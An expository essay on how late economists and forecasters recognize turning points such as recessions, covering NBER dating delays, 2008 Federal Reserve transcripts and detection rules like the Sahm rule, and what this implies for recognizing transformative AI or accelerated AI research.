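# How late observers recognize turning points, and what this implies for spotting AI transitions

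## Defining the turning point and dating its recognition

A turning point is the date at which a process changes direction or pace, such as the month in which an economy stops growing and begins to shrink, or the year in which its long-run growth rate rises permanently. People seldom notice a turning point when it happens. Economists have measured the delay most carefully for recessions, which governments want to counter while they are still under way. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar question about how long it would take anyone to notice if AI began to transform the economy or speed up its own development.

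In the United States, a small committee of macroeconomists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, dates recessions after the event. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant fall in economic activity that spreads widely and lasts more than a few months. The peak is the last month of the preceding expansion, and the trough is the last month of the recession. The committee looks at income, jobs, spending, sales and industrial output, and has no fixed formula for weighing them.

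The recognition lag is the time between a turning point and the date at which a named observer concludes that it has happened. For the committee, it has ranged from four to 21 months. Other writers have defined the lag differently. Fels (1968) noted in *The Recognition Patterns of Business Analysts* that the economists John Kareken and Robert Solow measured it up to the point when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, took action. Fels preferred to treat recognition as a process that runs from the first vague warnings to certainty. A figure for the lag therefore means little unless the reader knows whose recognition it measures and how certain that person had to be.

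Fels also saw that early confirmation is partly a forecast. A downturn has to last to count as a recession, so an analyst who announces a recession in its third month is predicting that the downturn will continue. Fels thought a turn became historical fact perhaps half a year after it happened, or sooner if the decline was steep. The committee's quickest call is consistent with this. It declared the February 2020 peak after four months because it judged the collapse deep and broad enough to count as a recession however brief it proved.

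### Where the months go

The lag has four parts, and an invented case keeps them apart better than a real one. Suppose a country's economy peaks in January.

| Month | What happens | Wait that ends | Months since the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | The statistics office publishes its first figure for February: output up 0.1 percent | Publication | 2 |
| May | The office revises February to a fall of 0.3 percent | Revision | 4 |
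| August | July's figure makes six falls in a row, more than the usual wobble of the series produces | Signal | 7 |
| December | The dating committee meets and names January as the peak | Declaration | 11 |

If this recession lasted ten months, it would end before the committee announced that it had begun. The example divides the delay into neat stages, but in a real downturn data for new months arrive while statisticians are still correcting earlier figures, so nobody can say exactly which stage a given week belonged to.

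The simplest delay is the wait for publication. Official figures describe a period that has already ended, and they take weeks to compile. To get around this, forecasters build nowcasts, which use the data they already have to estimate the present state of something before its official figure is out.

Revisions do more damage. Real-time data are the figures as published on a given day, before later corrections, and each edition is called a vintage. Some corrections follow a calendar, such as the benchmark revision, in which American statisticians check their survey-based job counts once a year against near-complete unemployment insurance records. Hamilton (2010), in *Calling Recessions in Real Time*, compared two vintages of GDP data for the 2001 recession. The figures of 30 January 2002 showed only a faint sign of a recession, which was already over by then. By the end of that year, the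 figures for the same quarters showed three successive declines, enough to meet the newspaper rule that two consecutive quarterly falls make a recession. According to NBER, the current figures do not show even two in a row, so the same rule would now find no recession.

Observers must then wait for a signal to stand out from noise. In Hamilton's figures for the United States from 1947 to 2004, GDP grew at an average annual rate of 4.5 percent in expansion quarters and shrank at 1.2 percent in recession quarters. The standard deviations were 3.2 and 3.5 points, so the two groups overlap a great deal. About a fifth of all quarters were recession quarters, so before seeing any data the chance of recession is 20 percent. A reading of 1.0 percent growth raises it only to 21 percent. If GDP had grown by 6 percent the quarter before, the chance after the same reading is only 11 percent. Most single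 readings are similarly uninformative, so observers have to wait for more.

An observer who acts on weaker evidence can recognize turning points sooner but will raise more false alarms, signaling turning points that haven't occurred. Whether an alarm is false depends on whose dates are treated as correct. Hamilton describes a recession index by the economists James Stock and Mark Watson that, when run over past data, seemed to give a false alarm in 1967, when the NBER records no recession. But the slowdown was real and widely noticed at the time, and Hamilton allows that one could reasonably have called it a recession.

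The last delay, before a declaration, is the committee's choice. It waits until it has no doubt that a peak or trough exists and the standard revisions are in. A trigger rule would remove this delay. It is a formula, fixed in advance, that declares a turning point or starts a policy when an indicator crosses a threshold. Hamilton adds that a mechanical rule would protect the dates from suspicion of political timing. But it would not fix late or wrong data, and a rule applied to first-release figures would be subject to all their errors.

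### Whose recognition counts

The lag in recognizing a turning point varies by observer. In the invented country, a trucking firm might see its orders drop in February. Bond traders, who can act on good odds without certainty, might respond in spring, most forecasters in summer, and the committee in December.

Professional forecasters are not always quick to recognize turning points. Fels scored ten widely read business publications on eight turning points after the Second World War and found that informed observers often did not know a reversal was under way until some months after it. The public may judge recovery by a different measure. For the committee, a recovery begins when activity stops falling, however low it is. Someone who judged by the number of jobs would have dated the recovery from the 2007–2009 recession to May 2014, when employment passed its old peak, nearly five years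 after the committee's trough of June 2009.

With AI, the gap between insiders and everyone else may matter most. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that scores on a benchmark index had been climbing about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The public could learn this on 5 November 2026, thirteen months after the speed-up began, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and news outlets covered it, including Scripps News in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic's staff could watch the scores as they came in, although a month or two of faster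 progress would have proved little to them either. Outsiders still lack most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

Publication did not settle the matter. Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met if overall capabilities advance, or the company expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Days before the report came out, the company stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version of the report that Anthropic had already met it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted text.

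### Recessions, trend shifts and thresholds

Recessions are temporary and recur. The dating committee has announced six peaks and six troughs since its creation in 1978, so designers of warning signals can test them on past cases. A trend shift is a lasting change in a long-run growth rate, and it is rare. Economists usually look for one in labor productivity, which is output per hour worked, or in total factor productivity, which RAND, a research institute, describes as the residual, meaning the growth left over after accounting for more hours of work and more capital.

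A trend shift is much harder to see than a recession, as a rough calculation from Hamilton's figures shows. If growth scatters around its average with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and if quarters were independent of one another, the average of *n* quarters would have a standard error of 3.2/√*n*. A change of size Δ would then equal two standard errors after about (2 × 3.2/Δ)² quarters, so halving the size of the change would quadruple the wait. The 5.7-point drop between a typical expansion quarter and a typical recession quarter would take between one and two quarters to detect, while a lasting rise of one point would take 41 quarters, or ten years. Quarters are not really independent, and analysts have better instruments than GDP alone, so the ten years is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

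A threshold in AI capability is different because people may not agree on what it is. The clearest case is a contract in which OpenAI promised Microsoft rights to its technology only until it reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Willison (2026) followed the wording over the years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but didn't specify which work counts or who judges. A later agreement between the companies reportedly tied AGI to systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit, which depends on the business as well as the technology. Fortune (2025) noted that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI. The companies then agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any such declaration,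 but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that they published no criteria and named no members. In April 2026 they amended the deal again so that payments no longer depended on technical progress, and Willison took this as the end of the clause. Although the companies had billions of dollars at stake, they never published a test that an outsider could apply.

Even a sharper definition can leave no way to tell when it has been met. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI for which the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up using AI to code. The definition is clear, but they had been predicting the date from METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, and they conceded that nobody knows what task length would correspond to the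 milestone, or whether any finite length would.

### When would transformative AI begin?

Most writers call the large event transformative AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Economists now usually add speed to the definition. *Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, defines the transformation as at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution and vastly faster.

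The comparison to the Industrial Revolution conveys the size of a transition but is a poor way to date it, because the Industrial Revolution has at least two possible dates. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, uses the conventional start of 1760 and observes that growth in world output picked up only around 1850. Someone watching the technology and someone watching the growth rate would date the turning point ninety years apart, even if each recognized it immediately. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, allows for a similar gap with AI, since an impact on that scale might be more or less "locked in" well before anyone feels it.

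Karnofsky also offered a more detailed version, one branch of which can only be applied in hindsight. AI scientists would qualify if they developed, unaided, a technology that "ultimately becomes widely credited" as the main driver of such a transition. Another branch, which is easier to check, covers AI that can do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) remark in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of the tasks people did in 1800, so a share of "human tasks" is ambiguous without a base year.

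Other definitions use a multiple of the growth rate. Cotra, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), put transformative AI at a tenfold acceleration of growth. The world economy grows at 2 to 3 percent a year, so this means 20 to 30 percent, and at 30 percent output doubles in under three years. Her written definition, quoted by Kokotajlo, refers to the acceleration that would follow if people used the software everywhere it was profitable. The turning point then comes when the software exists, though slow adoption could keep its effect out of the growth figures for years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also list a definition based on measured growth of 30 percent, which would be met only after adoption. In their 2025 research agenda, they set a lower bar of growth in total factor productivity at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports.

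A higher threshold for what counts as a turning point shortens the recognition lag but places the turning point later in the transition. If the threshold were a jump from 3 to 30 percent growth, the change would far exceed the ordinary noise in a single quarter, so an observer would recognize it almost as soon as the figures came out, but the transition would already be far along. A lower threshold puts the turning point earlier and makes it harder to see. Someone who compares two recognition lags without comparing the definitions behind them may well prefer the wrong one, because the shorter lag may only reflect a later turning point.

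Definitions based on AI research automation, the share of the work of building AI that AI does itself, tend to give the earliest dates. Anthropic's threshold is one example, and the "Superhuman AI Researcher" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is another. That milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather have automated researchers alone than the best human researchers in the world without any AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast it for 2027.

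In a hypothetical transition, AI doubles the pace of research at a single company in 2030. By 2031 that company could do without its human researchers, and by 2033 its systems can do most of the jobs that existed in 2016 at a competitive price. Because firms take time to reorganize, productivity growth triples only in 2037, and output growth reaches 30 percent in 2042, if it ever does. Each of these five dates is a defensible turning point, and they span twelve years. The order could also differ. Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters for safety, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, could fall years before growth accelerates, because winning a political or military contest may take less time than rebuilding an economy. He acknowledges that it could also fall at the same time or later, and his scenarios show that the gap is possible but not how likely it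 is.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that any single indicator has a point that marks a sharp boundary, and prefer to follow many indicators together. That approach is sensible for research but makes it hard to write a trigger rule. Different definitions already lead to different conclusions. By Cotra's reading, Anthropic had crossed its research threshold by November 2026, while the Stanford lab, which follows output, productivity and other economic series, saw no decisive evidence of a transformation as of 1 July.

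## Measuring how late recessions are recognized

The dating committee announced its first turning point in June 1980 and its twelfth in July 2021. NBER publishes the delay for each announcement, in months from the peak or trough. The table's last column shows how much of each recession remained when the committee announced that it had begun.

| Peak | Announced | Delay (months) | Trough | Announced | Delay (months) | Recession left when the committee announced the peak |
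|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 3 June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 8 July 1981 | 12 | 1 month |
| July 1981 | 6 January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 July 1983 | 8 | 10 months |
| July 1990 | 25 April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | 22 December 1992 | 21 | None, over for a month |
| March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 17 July 2003 | 20 | None, in its last month |
| December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 | 6 months |
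| February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 15 | None, over for two months |
| **Average** | | **7.3** | | | **15.2** | |

With six cases of each kind, a single recession can move these averages a lot. Without the December 2007 peak, the average for peaks would be 6.4 months.

Michaillat (2026), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, gives the average delay for the same six peaks as 6.3 months. Each delay is a month shorter because Michaillat counts from the first month of the recession, which is the month after the peak. Either count is fine, but a comparison between the committee and a faster method is fair only if both delays are counted from the same month. Mixing the counts could make a three-month lead over the committee look like two months.

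The delays are long relative to the recessions. The six recessions lasted 58 months in total, and 41 of those months had passed by the time the committee announced the starts, counting the month of each announcement. When their starts were announced, two recessions were already over and a third was in its last month. Only the two longest, which lasted 16 and 18 months, had more than a month left. In the worst case, the committee announced the July 1980 trough on 8 July 1981 and later chose July 1981 as the next peak. The public therefore got official word of the expansion in the month it ended.

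### Why the committee waits

A downturn has to meet each of the committee's criteria (depth, spread and duration) to some degree, but an extreme result on one can make up for a weak result on another, as in the two-month collapse of 2020.

Since no fixed rule binds the committee, its members can also use data to which they usually give little weight, such as weekly claims for unemployment insurance. The official monthly job figures refer to the pay period or week that includes the 12th of the month, and most of the layoffs in March 2020 came after that. The weekly claims showed the collapse, and the committee decided that this time they were unusually informative. A formula written in 2019 would probably have left claims out.

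The committee also waits to announce a peak until it is confident that activity has already fallen far enough to count as a recession, even if it began to rise again immediately, as it explained in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008). This rule removes most of the forecasting that Fels found in early calls. It has also kept the official dates stable, and the committee has never changed a date it has announced.

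The committee published that explanation one week into a recession, when its chronology still gave November 2001 as the latest turning point. In it, the committee called real GDP the best single measure of economic activity. But when the committee met in late November 2008, the GDP estimates showed a slight fall in the last quarter of 2007, a rise in each of the next two quarters, and another slight fall in the third quarter of 2008. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) explains that the members relied on other evidence. Payroll employment had peaked in December 2007 and fallen every month since, and the other monthly series had peaked at various times between November 2007 and June 2008. An observer who relied on GDP would have had no reason to suspect a recession before the autumn.

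NBER gives no separate explanation for why troughs take twice as long to announce as peaks, but its procedure suggests one. If the economy falls again soon after an apparent trough, the committee has to decide whether a new recession has begun or the old one has resumed. It decides mainly by how long and how strong the upturn was, so it has to wait before dating the trough. The labor market makes troughs harder to identify because it often keeps getting worse after output has turned. Unemployment rose for 15 months after the March 1991 trough, and payroll employment did not reach its low until eight months after the June 2009 trough. In April 2010, ten months after the 2009 trough, the committee considered whether to announce one and issued a memo that one of its members lists under the title "No Trough Announced" (Frankel, in *Official BCDC Announcements*).

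Dates that arrive this late can't help a government fight a recession. Two weeks after the December 2008 announcement, the Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) advised Congress that by the time of an official declaration "the recession may be history". It added that there is often little doubt about a recession well before the committee announces it. Records from 2008 make it possible to check the second claim.

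### What the Federal Reserve believed in 2008

The Federal Reserve released the transcripts of its 2008 policy meetings in February 2014. Readers can use them to trace what its officials believed almost month by month.

On 9 January 2008, in the first month of the recession, David Stockton presented the Federal Reserve staff's forecast and told policymakers, "We are not ready to make a recession call yet." The evidence recorded in *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on January 9, 2008* (2008) was mixed. Private employers had cut 13,000 jobs in December, when the staff had expected them to add about 50,000, and the unemployment rate had risen 0.3 percentage points. But consumers were spending more than the staff had predicted, and the staff had just raised its estimate of growth in the last quarter of 2007 from roughly zero to about 1¼ percent.

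Stockton also said that the staff would call a recession when they saw weak spending figures, but that those figures arrive a month or two late, so by March they might conclude that a recession may have started in December. This is very nearly what happened. Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman and a former member of the dating committee, was more worried than the staff and put the odds of a recession that year at 50 percent or higher.

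Three weeks later Janet Yellen, who then ran the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, judged the economy to be "at, if not beyond, the brink of recession", according to Bloomberg's *Yellen Saw Economy at ‘Brink of Recession’ in January 2008* (2014). The staff disagreed, but she was right. It is hard to know how much credit to give a single call, because with more than a dozen officials at the meeting, somebody is likely to be early. A fair test would also count any recessions she had predicted that never came.

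The staff changed its mind on 18 March, about three months after the peak. In the Federal Reserve (2008) transcript of that day's meeting, Stockton listed a loss of 101,000 private jobs in February, downward revisions showing job losses in December and January too, and falling industrial production. Several of the series that the dating committee consults seemed to have peaked between October and January. The central forecast in the New York Fed's *Blackbook* (2008), a briefing dated four days earlier, was also a mild recession.

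Stockton still stressed that this was a forecast and listed reasons to doubt it. Car sales had softened but not collapsed, for instance, and businesses were gloomier about the economy than about their own prospects. He forecast a shallow recession, with unemployment rising to 5¾ percent.

By late June 2008, Federal Reserve officials had largely stopped expecting a recession. Spending had been stronger than expected, and the staff decided that it had cut its forecast too much in the spring. It now estimated growth of 1.1 percent in the first quarter and 1.7 percent in the second. In the Federal Reserve (2008) transcript of the June meeting, an official summarizing the policymakers' own forecasts told them, "Most of you think the economy will skirt recession." The recession had begun almost six months earlier. This mattered for policy because the staff had raised its assumed path for interest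 rates, to a full percentage point higher by the end of 2009, and most policymakers thought even that path was too low.

According to CNNMoney (2014), Bernanke was absolutely sure that the country was in recession only after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in mid-September. Officials still underestimated the recession's severity in December, when they expected unemployment to peak at 8.25 percent rather than the 10 percent it reached.

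Stekler and Talwar (2011), in *Economic Forecasting in the Great Recession*, concluded from the published minutes that the Federal Reserve recognized the recession only at its meeting of 28–29 October, a lag of ten months. They used the minutes because the staff forecasts were still secret. The transcripts, released three years later, support a lag of three months for the staff if its first call counts. Both figures are defensible, because the staff recognized the recession in March, backed away from that conclusion by June and returned to it in the autumn. Anyone who scores a warning system has to decide how to count a correct alarm that its operators later cancel. If the alarm is meant to trigger an expensive response, the ten-month figure is probably the fairer measure.

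### What private forecasters believed in 2008

Stekler and Talwar mainly studied private economists, using a monthly *Wall Street Journal* survey of 50 to 60 of them. The survey asked for the odds of a recession within twelve months and for forecasts of GDP growth in each quarter. The two sets of answers give different dates for when the economists recognized a recession.

The average odds passed 50 percent in March 2008, the same month the Federal Reserve's staff made its call. But the average growth forecast for every quarter of 2008 stayed above zero until Lehman failed. This average hid a split among the economists, 40 to 50 percent of whom predicted between March and May that output would fall in the first or second quarter. Far fewer did so from June to September, when the Federal Reserve was also growing more hopeful. In October nearly all predicted a recession.

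The growth forecasts were more reasonable than they look now, because the GDP figures available at the time showed no decline until the third quarter. An economist who forecast slight growth for the spring correctly predicted the published number, so the odds are the better measure of recognition. Stekler and Talwar also found that the spread of the forecasts widened at the turning point, kept widening through the recession and narrowed near the trough. They wondered whether disagreement itself could serve as an indicator, but did not settle the question.

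Other surveys fit the same pattern. At the start of 2008, the Blue Chip consensus, an average of business forecasts, allowed only for a slightly sluggish start to the year. By 10 October, it showed output shrinking from the third quarter (Atlanta Fed, 2008). In November, 96 percent of a panel from the National Association for Business Economics believed a recession had begun. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, half dated the start to late 2007 or early 2008, while more than a third chose the third quarter of 2008.

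The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveyed forecasters that month, and they estimated that the recession had begun in April and would last 14 months, according to The Bond Buyer's *Professional Forecasters See 14-Month Recession*. Their start date was about three months too late, and their end date was right to within a month or so. They badly underestimated the depth, expecting output to shrink at an annual rate of 2.9 percent in the fourth quarter, when the real-time figure was 6.3 percent.

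The Congressional Research Service was therefore right, but by a small margin, because nearly everyone was sure of the recession only about one or two months before the committee announced it on 1 December. Statistical models were no quicker. Michaillat notes that two well-known ones signaled the recession only in January 2009.

### Has recognition become faster?

Observers were not obviously slower to recognize earlier recessions than the 2008 one. In *The Recognition Pattern*, part of a book with C. Elton Hinshaw, Fels (1968) went through his scores for business publications one turning point at a time. After the November 1948 peak, it took four and a half months for any of them to conclude that a recession was under way, and they reached near unanimity only in May 1949, six months after the peak. After the July 1953 peak, most had acknowledged the decline by November.

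The 1957 peak also came in July, and recognition spread quickly once President Eisenhower remarked on 30 October that the economy was "taking a breather". Until then, forecasters had been relying on a badly wrong official figure, which showed businesses running down their inventories in early 1957, so they thought the adjustment was already over. Later figures showed that inventories had been growing. In 2008, with fifty years of improvements in statistics and far more forecasters, near-unanimity took ten months. The 2008 downturn was mild at first, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but it shows no sign that recognition had become faster.

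Fels attributed the late recognition of the 1948 recession not only to poor data but also to forecasters' recent experience. They had just lived through a depression and a war, and could not tell how much of what they knew about the economy still held. They had also predicted a postwar slump that never came and mistaken a 1947 dip in industrial production for a recession, so they were cautious when a real one arrived. An observer facing an unfamiliar kind of change is likely to be unsure which old patterns still apply and to have a history of false alarms.

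Fels's analysts recognized troughs sooner than peaks, while the dating committee has done the opposite. Base rates may explain part of this. NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* shows that between 1945 and 2009 recessions lasted 11 months on average and expansions 59. If turning points came at random, any given month of an expansion would have about a 1.7 percent chance (1 in 59) of being its last, compared with 9 percent (1 in 11) for a month of a recession. Analysts in a recession already expect it to end soon, so a few good figures can persuade them that it has, but they need much stronger evidence to conclude that an expansion has ended. The difference in base rates helps the committee little, because it won't declare a trough just because one has probably occurred.

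### How often forecasters miss recessions

The American record covers a handful of recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) uses a larger sample, comparing forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries (29 advanced, 34 emerging) from 1992 to 2014. The forecasts are the monthly averages of private forecasts collected by the firm Consensus Economics and those the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes each April and October. An, Jalles and Loungani counted any year in which output fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years. They treated a recession as missed if the forecast was still for growth.

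| Forecast made in | Recessions missed by private forecasters (of 153) | Recessions missed by the IMF (of 153) | False alarms by private forecasters (of 1,153 other years) | Average private overestimate of growth in recession years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 147 | 8 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 136 | 18 | 4.8 |
| April of the recession year | 69 | 72 | 27 | 2.0 |
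| October of the recession year | 35 | 40 | 33 | 0.4 |

The October forecasts from the recession year come closer to testing recognition than the forecasts from the year before, which test prediction. Prediction is harder than recognition, and a warning system for the present doesn't need it. With three-quarters of the year gone, private forecasters still expected growth in 23 percent of the countries where output fell. These forecasts can't be used to measure the lag in months, because a yearly total doesn't show when the downturn began. In some of the misses, the forecast was just above zero and the result just below it.

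Loungani reached a similar conclusion earlier in *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts*, which covered industrialized and developing countries from 1989 to 1998. He called the record of failure to predict recessions "virtually unblemished". Forecasters have improved somewhat since. An and colleagues found that in April of the recession year, private forecasters missed 45 of the 70 recessions in the earlier part of their sample and 24 of the 83 from the Great Recession onward. But many of the later recessions were probably part of the same worldwide slump, so they amount to fewer than 83 independent tests.

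The sample may also overstate forecasters' accuracy, because it includes only countries that private forecasters follow. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a wider count of IMF forecasts since 1988 by the economist Andrew Brigden. In that count, the IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year they occurred, compared with a little over half in the sample of 63 countries. The wider count includes small economies such as Nauru, where limited statistics probably slow recognition.

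Forecasters may react slowly because they are afraid of being wrong in public. Stekler and Talwar suggested that economists may think it worse to announce a recession that never comes than to miss one that does. The table is consistent with this. At the early dates, missed recessions greatly outnumber false alarms, even though false alarms were possible in over seven times as many years.

An and colleagues also found that after forecasters cut a forecast, their next revision tended to be another cut. If forecasters had used all the available news at once, nobody could have predicted a revision from the previous one, so they were taking in bad news gradually. Sudden crises were not the reason, because the results barely changed when the researchers left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis.

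An and colleagues also looked at booms, which they defined as years when growth was more than one standard deviation above a country's average. Forecasters missed these too, and were no faster to recognize them than recessions. The average forecast had essentially caught up with the outcome by December of a recession year, but was still about 1.5 points too low by December of a boom year. An and colleagues took this as some evidence that forecasters lack information, or models that can produce large swings, rather than the incentive to speak up. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a forecaster who dislikes standing out from the crowd also has a reason to tone down an unusually good forecast.

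## Choosing a detection rule

Forecasters and committees are slow to call turning points, so economists have tried using formulas instead. Anyone can apply a trigger rule on the day the data come out and get the same answer as everyone else. But its designer has to choose the threshold in advance, and that choice determines how soon the rule signals and how often it raises a false alarm.

### The Sahm rule

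The best-known rule comes from the economist Claudia Sahm, who proposed it in 2019 in a plan for sending stimulus payments to households in recessions. It needs only the monthly unemployment rate, *u*. The user averages the latest three months, finds the lowest such average in the previous twelve months, and subtracts:

average(t) = [u(t) + u(t−1) + u(t−2)] / 3

indicator(t) = average(t) − lowest average in the twelve months before t

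The rule signals a recession when the indicator reaches 0.5 percentage points. Averaging reduces monthly noise, and comparing the average with a recent low avoids having to decide what unemployment rate is normal.

In July 2024, for example, the rule only just signaled a recession. The official US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in May, 4.1 in June and 4.3 in July, an average of 4.13. The lowest three-month average of the previous year was 3.60, from May to July 2023, when the rates were 3.7, 3.6 and 3.5 percent. The difference was 0.53 percentage points. Michaillat and Saez (2024) point out in *Has the Recession Started?* that the official rate is rounded to one decimal. With unrounded rates, the difference was 0.49 in July, just short of the threshold, and 0.54 in August.

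No recession seems to have followed. The dating committee has never taken more than twelve months to announce a peak, and by October 2026 it had not announced one for 2023 or 2024.

Sahm's half-point threshold is based on past data. In June 2003 the indicator reached 0.5 with no recession under way, so any lower threshold would have produced a false alarm. The rule caught all nine recessions between 1960 and 2022 with no false alarms, partly because the threshold fits those years. It fails on older data, which are a fairer test. Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data*, also ran it on earlier American figures and found false alarms in 1934, 1947 and 1959. In 1934 the indicator reached 3.98 points, nearly eight times the threshold. Roughly a fifth of American workers were unemployed that year, so a rise of half a point meant much less than it does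 now.

### Adding job vacancies

When a recession begins, unemployment rises and employers post fewer jobs. Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez combine both signs in their Michez rule. They pair Sahm's unemployment indicator with a vacancy indicator, which measures how far the three-month average of the vacancy rate (job openings as a share of the labor force) has fallen below its high of the past twelve months. Their combined indicator is the smaller of the two, so it is high only when unemployment and vacancies have both worsened.

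The Michez rule is faster than the Sahm rule despite its extra condition, because unemployment and vacancies tend to give misleading blips at different times. Unemployment gave one in 2003 and vacancies in 1967, and taking the smaller of the two numbers removes most of both. With less noise to avoid, Michaillat and Saez could lower the threshold to 0.29 points. Michaillat reports that the published rule detects recessions an average of 1.2 months after they start, compared with 2.7 for the Sahm rule, and that its longest delay is three months rather than seven. The exception was 2008, when vacancies were slow to fall and the Michez rule detected the recession two months after the Sahm rule.

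Users would receive the signal later than these delays suggest. Each month's figures come out in the first week of the next, which adds about a month. Michaillat and Saez's 2024 draft also dated a detection one month earlier whenever the previous month's reading was closer to the threshold. That is a sensible way to date a recession, but it makes the rule look faster than it would have been in real time.

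The rule has an upper threshold as well. Econbrowser's *Michaillat-Saez Recession Indicator* (2025) puts it at 0.81 points, and a reading above it means that a recession has certainly begun. Between the thresholds, the probability is the share of the distance covered. The indicator stood at 0.54 in August 2024, so:

(0.54 − 0.29) / (0.81 − 0.29) = 48 percent

This is based on the assumption that a true threshold exists and is equally likely to lie anywhere in the band, not on a count of how often such readings have preceded recessions.

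The indicator crossed the 0.29 threshold in the spring of 2024. In March 2025 Michaillat told the radio station KAZU (2025) that a recession had been under way since the previous April. By June the indicator was much lower but still above the threshold, and Econbrowser concluded both that the country was still in the same recession and that the probability of a recession was low. Those conclusions are hard to reconcile, and the rule had no clear way to withdraw an alarm.

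### Markov-switching models

Another family of methods, called Markov-switching models, treats recession as a hidden state. Nobody directly observes whether the economy is expanding or contracting, but the state affects the growth figures, so a model can infer the state from them. These models assume that the economy switches between states and that the odds of the next state depend only on the present one.

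A simple version by Marcelle Chauvet and James Hamilton uses only GDP growth. Its inputs are the typical growth rate in each state (expansion or recession), the usual scatter around that rate, and the chance that the state will last another quarter. By the committee's dates, 95 percent of expansion quarters were followed by another expansion quarter, and 78 percent of recession quarters by another recession quarter. Each quarter, the model starts from the previous probability of recession, adjusts it for the chance of a switch, and then adjusts it again for the new growth figure.

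These steps produce the 11 percent chance of recession that Hamilton gives for a quarter of 1 percent growth after one of 6 percent. After the strong quarter, the chance that the economy was in recession is 7.4 percent. The chance for the next quarter, before its figure arrives, is

0.074 × 0.78 + 0.926 × 0.05 = 0.10

The first term covers a recession that continues, and the second covers an expansion that ends. Growth of 1 percent is weak but not unusual in an expansion, so it barely raises the probability of recession. Several bad quarters in a row would raise it quickly, because each update starts from a higher probability. Later figures also change the model's estimates for earlier quarters.

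Chauvet and Hamilton also let the model estimate the states from GDP alone, without the committee's dates. The model estimated average growth of 4.6 percent in one state and −0.5 percent in the other, and the periods it assigned to the second state closely matched the official recessions. This is decent evidence that the committee's recessions are a real feature of the data.

First-release figures made the model much less reliable, so Chauvet and Hamilton chose to wait one more quarter for revisions. They would declare a recession when its probability rose above 65 percent, and declare it over when the probability fell below 35 percent. These precautions removed nearly all of the model's speed advantage over the committee. Of the five recessions from 1980 to 2007 that the committee announced, the model called three one to three months later than the committee did, and a fourth two months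 earlier. It called the fifth seven months earlier, in November 1979, but the committee later dated that peak to January 1980, so the model had declared a recession two months before the expansion officially ended.

### How the models did in 2008

Several economists were publishing their models' readings monthly when the 2007–2009 recession began, so Hamilton could check what each model had shown at the time.

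The worst record belonged to a model by Jonathan Wright that used interest rates. Long-term rates usually exceed short-term ones, and recessions have often followed periods when they did not. Wright's formula turned the gap between ten-year and three-month Treasury rates, together with the Federal Reserve's policy rate, into the probability of a recession within the next year:

probability = Φ(−2.17 − 0.76 × gap + 0.35 × policy rate)

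Φ is the function that converts a score on the normal curve into a probability. The probability peaked at 50 percent in April 2007 and then fell steadily. For 20 August 2008, nearly eight months into the recession, Hamilton's 2010 working paper gives 10 percent, while the 2011 article, as Michaillat quotes it, gives 0.1 percent. The formula supports the lower figure, because the gap that summer was about 2.2 points and the policy rate was 2 percent, which gives a score of about −3.1 and a probability of about 0.1 percent.

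The warning disappeared because the Federal Reserve had responded to the recession. It had cut its policy rate from 5.25 percent, which also widened the gap, and both changes reduce the formula's result.

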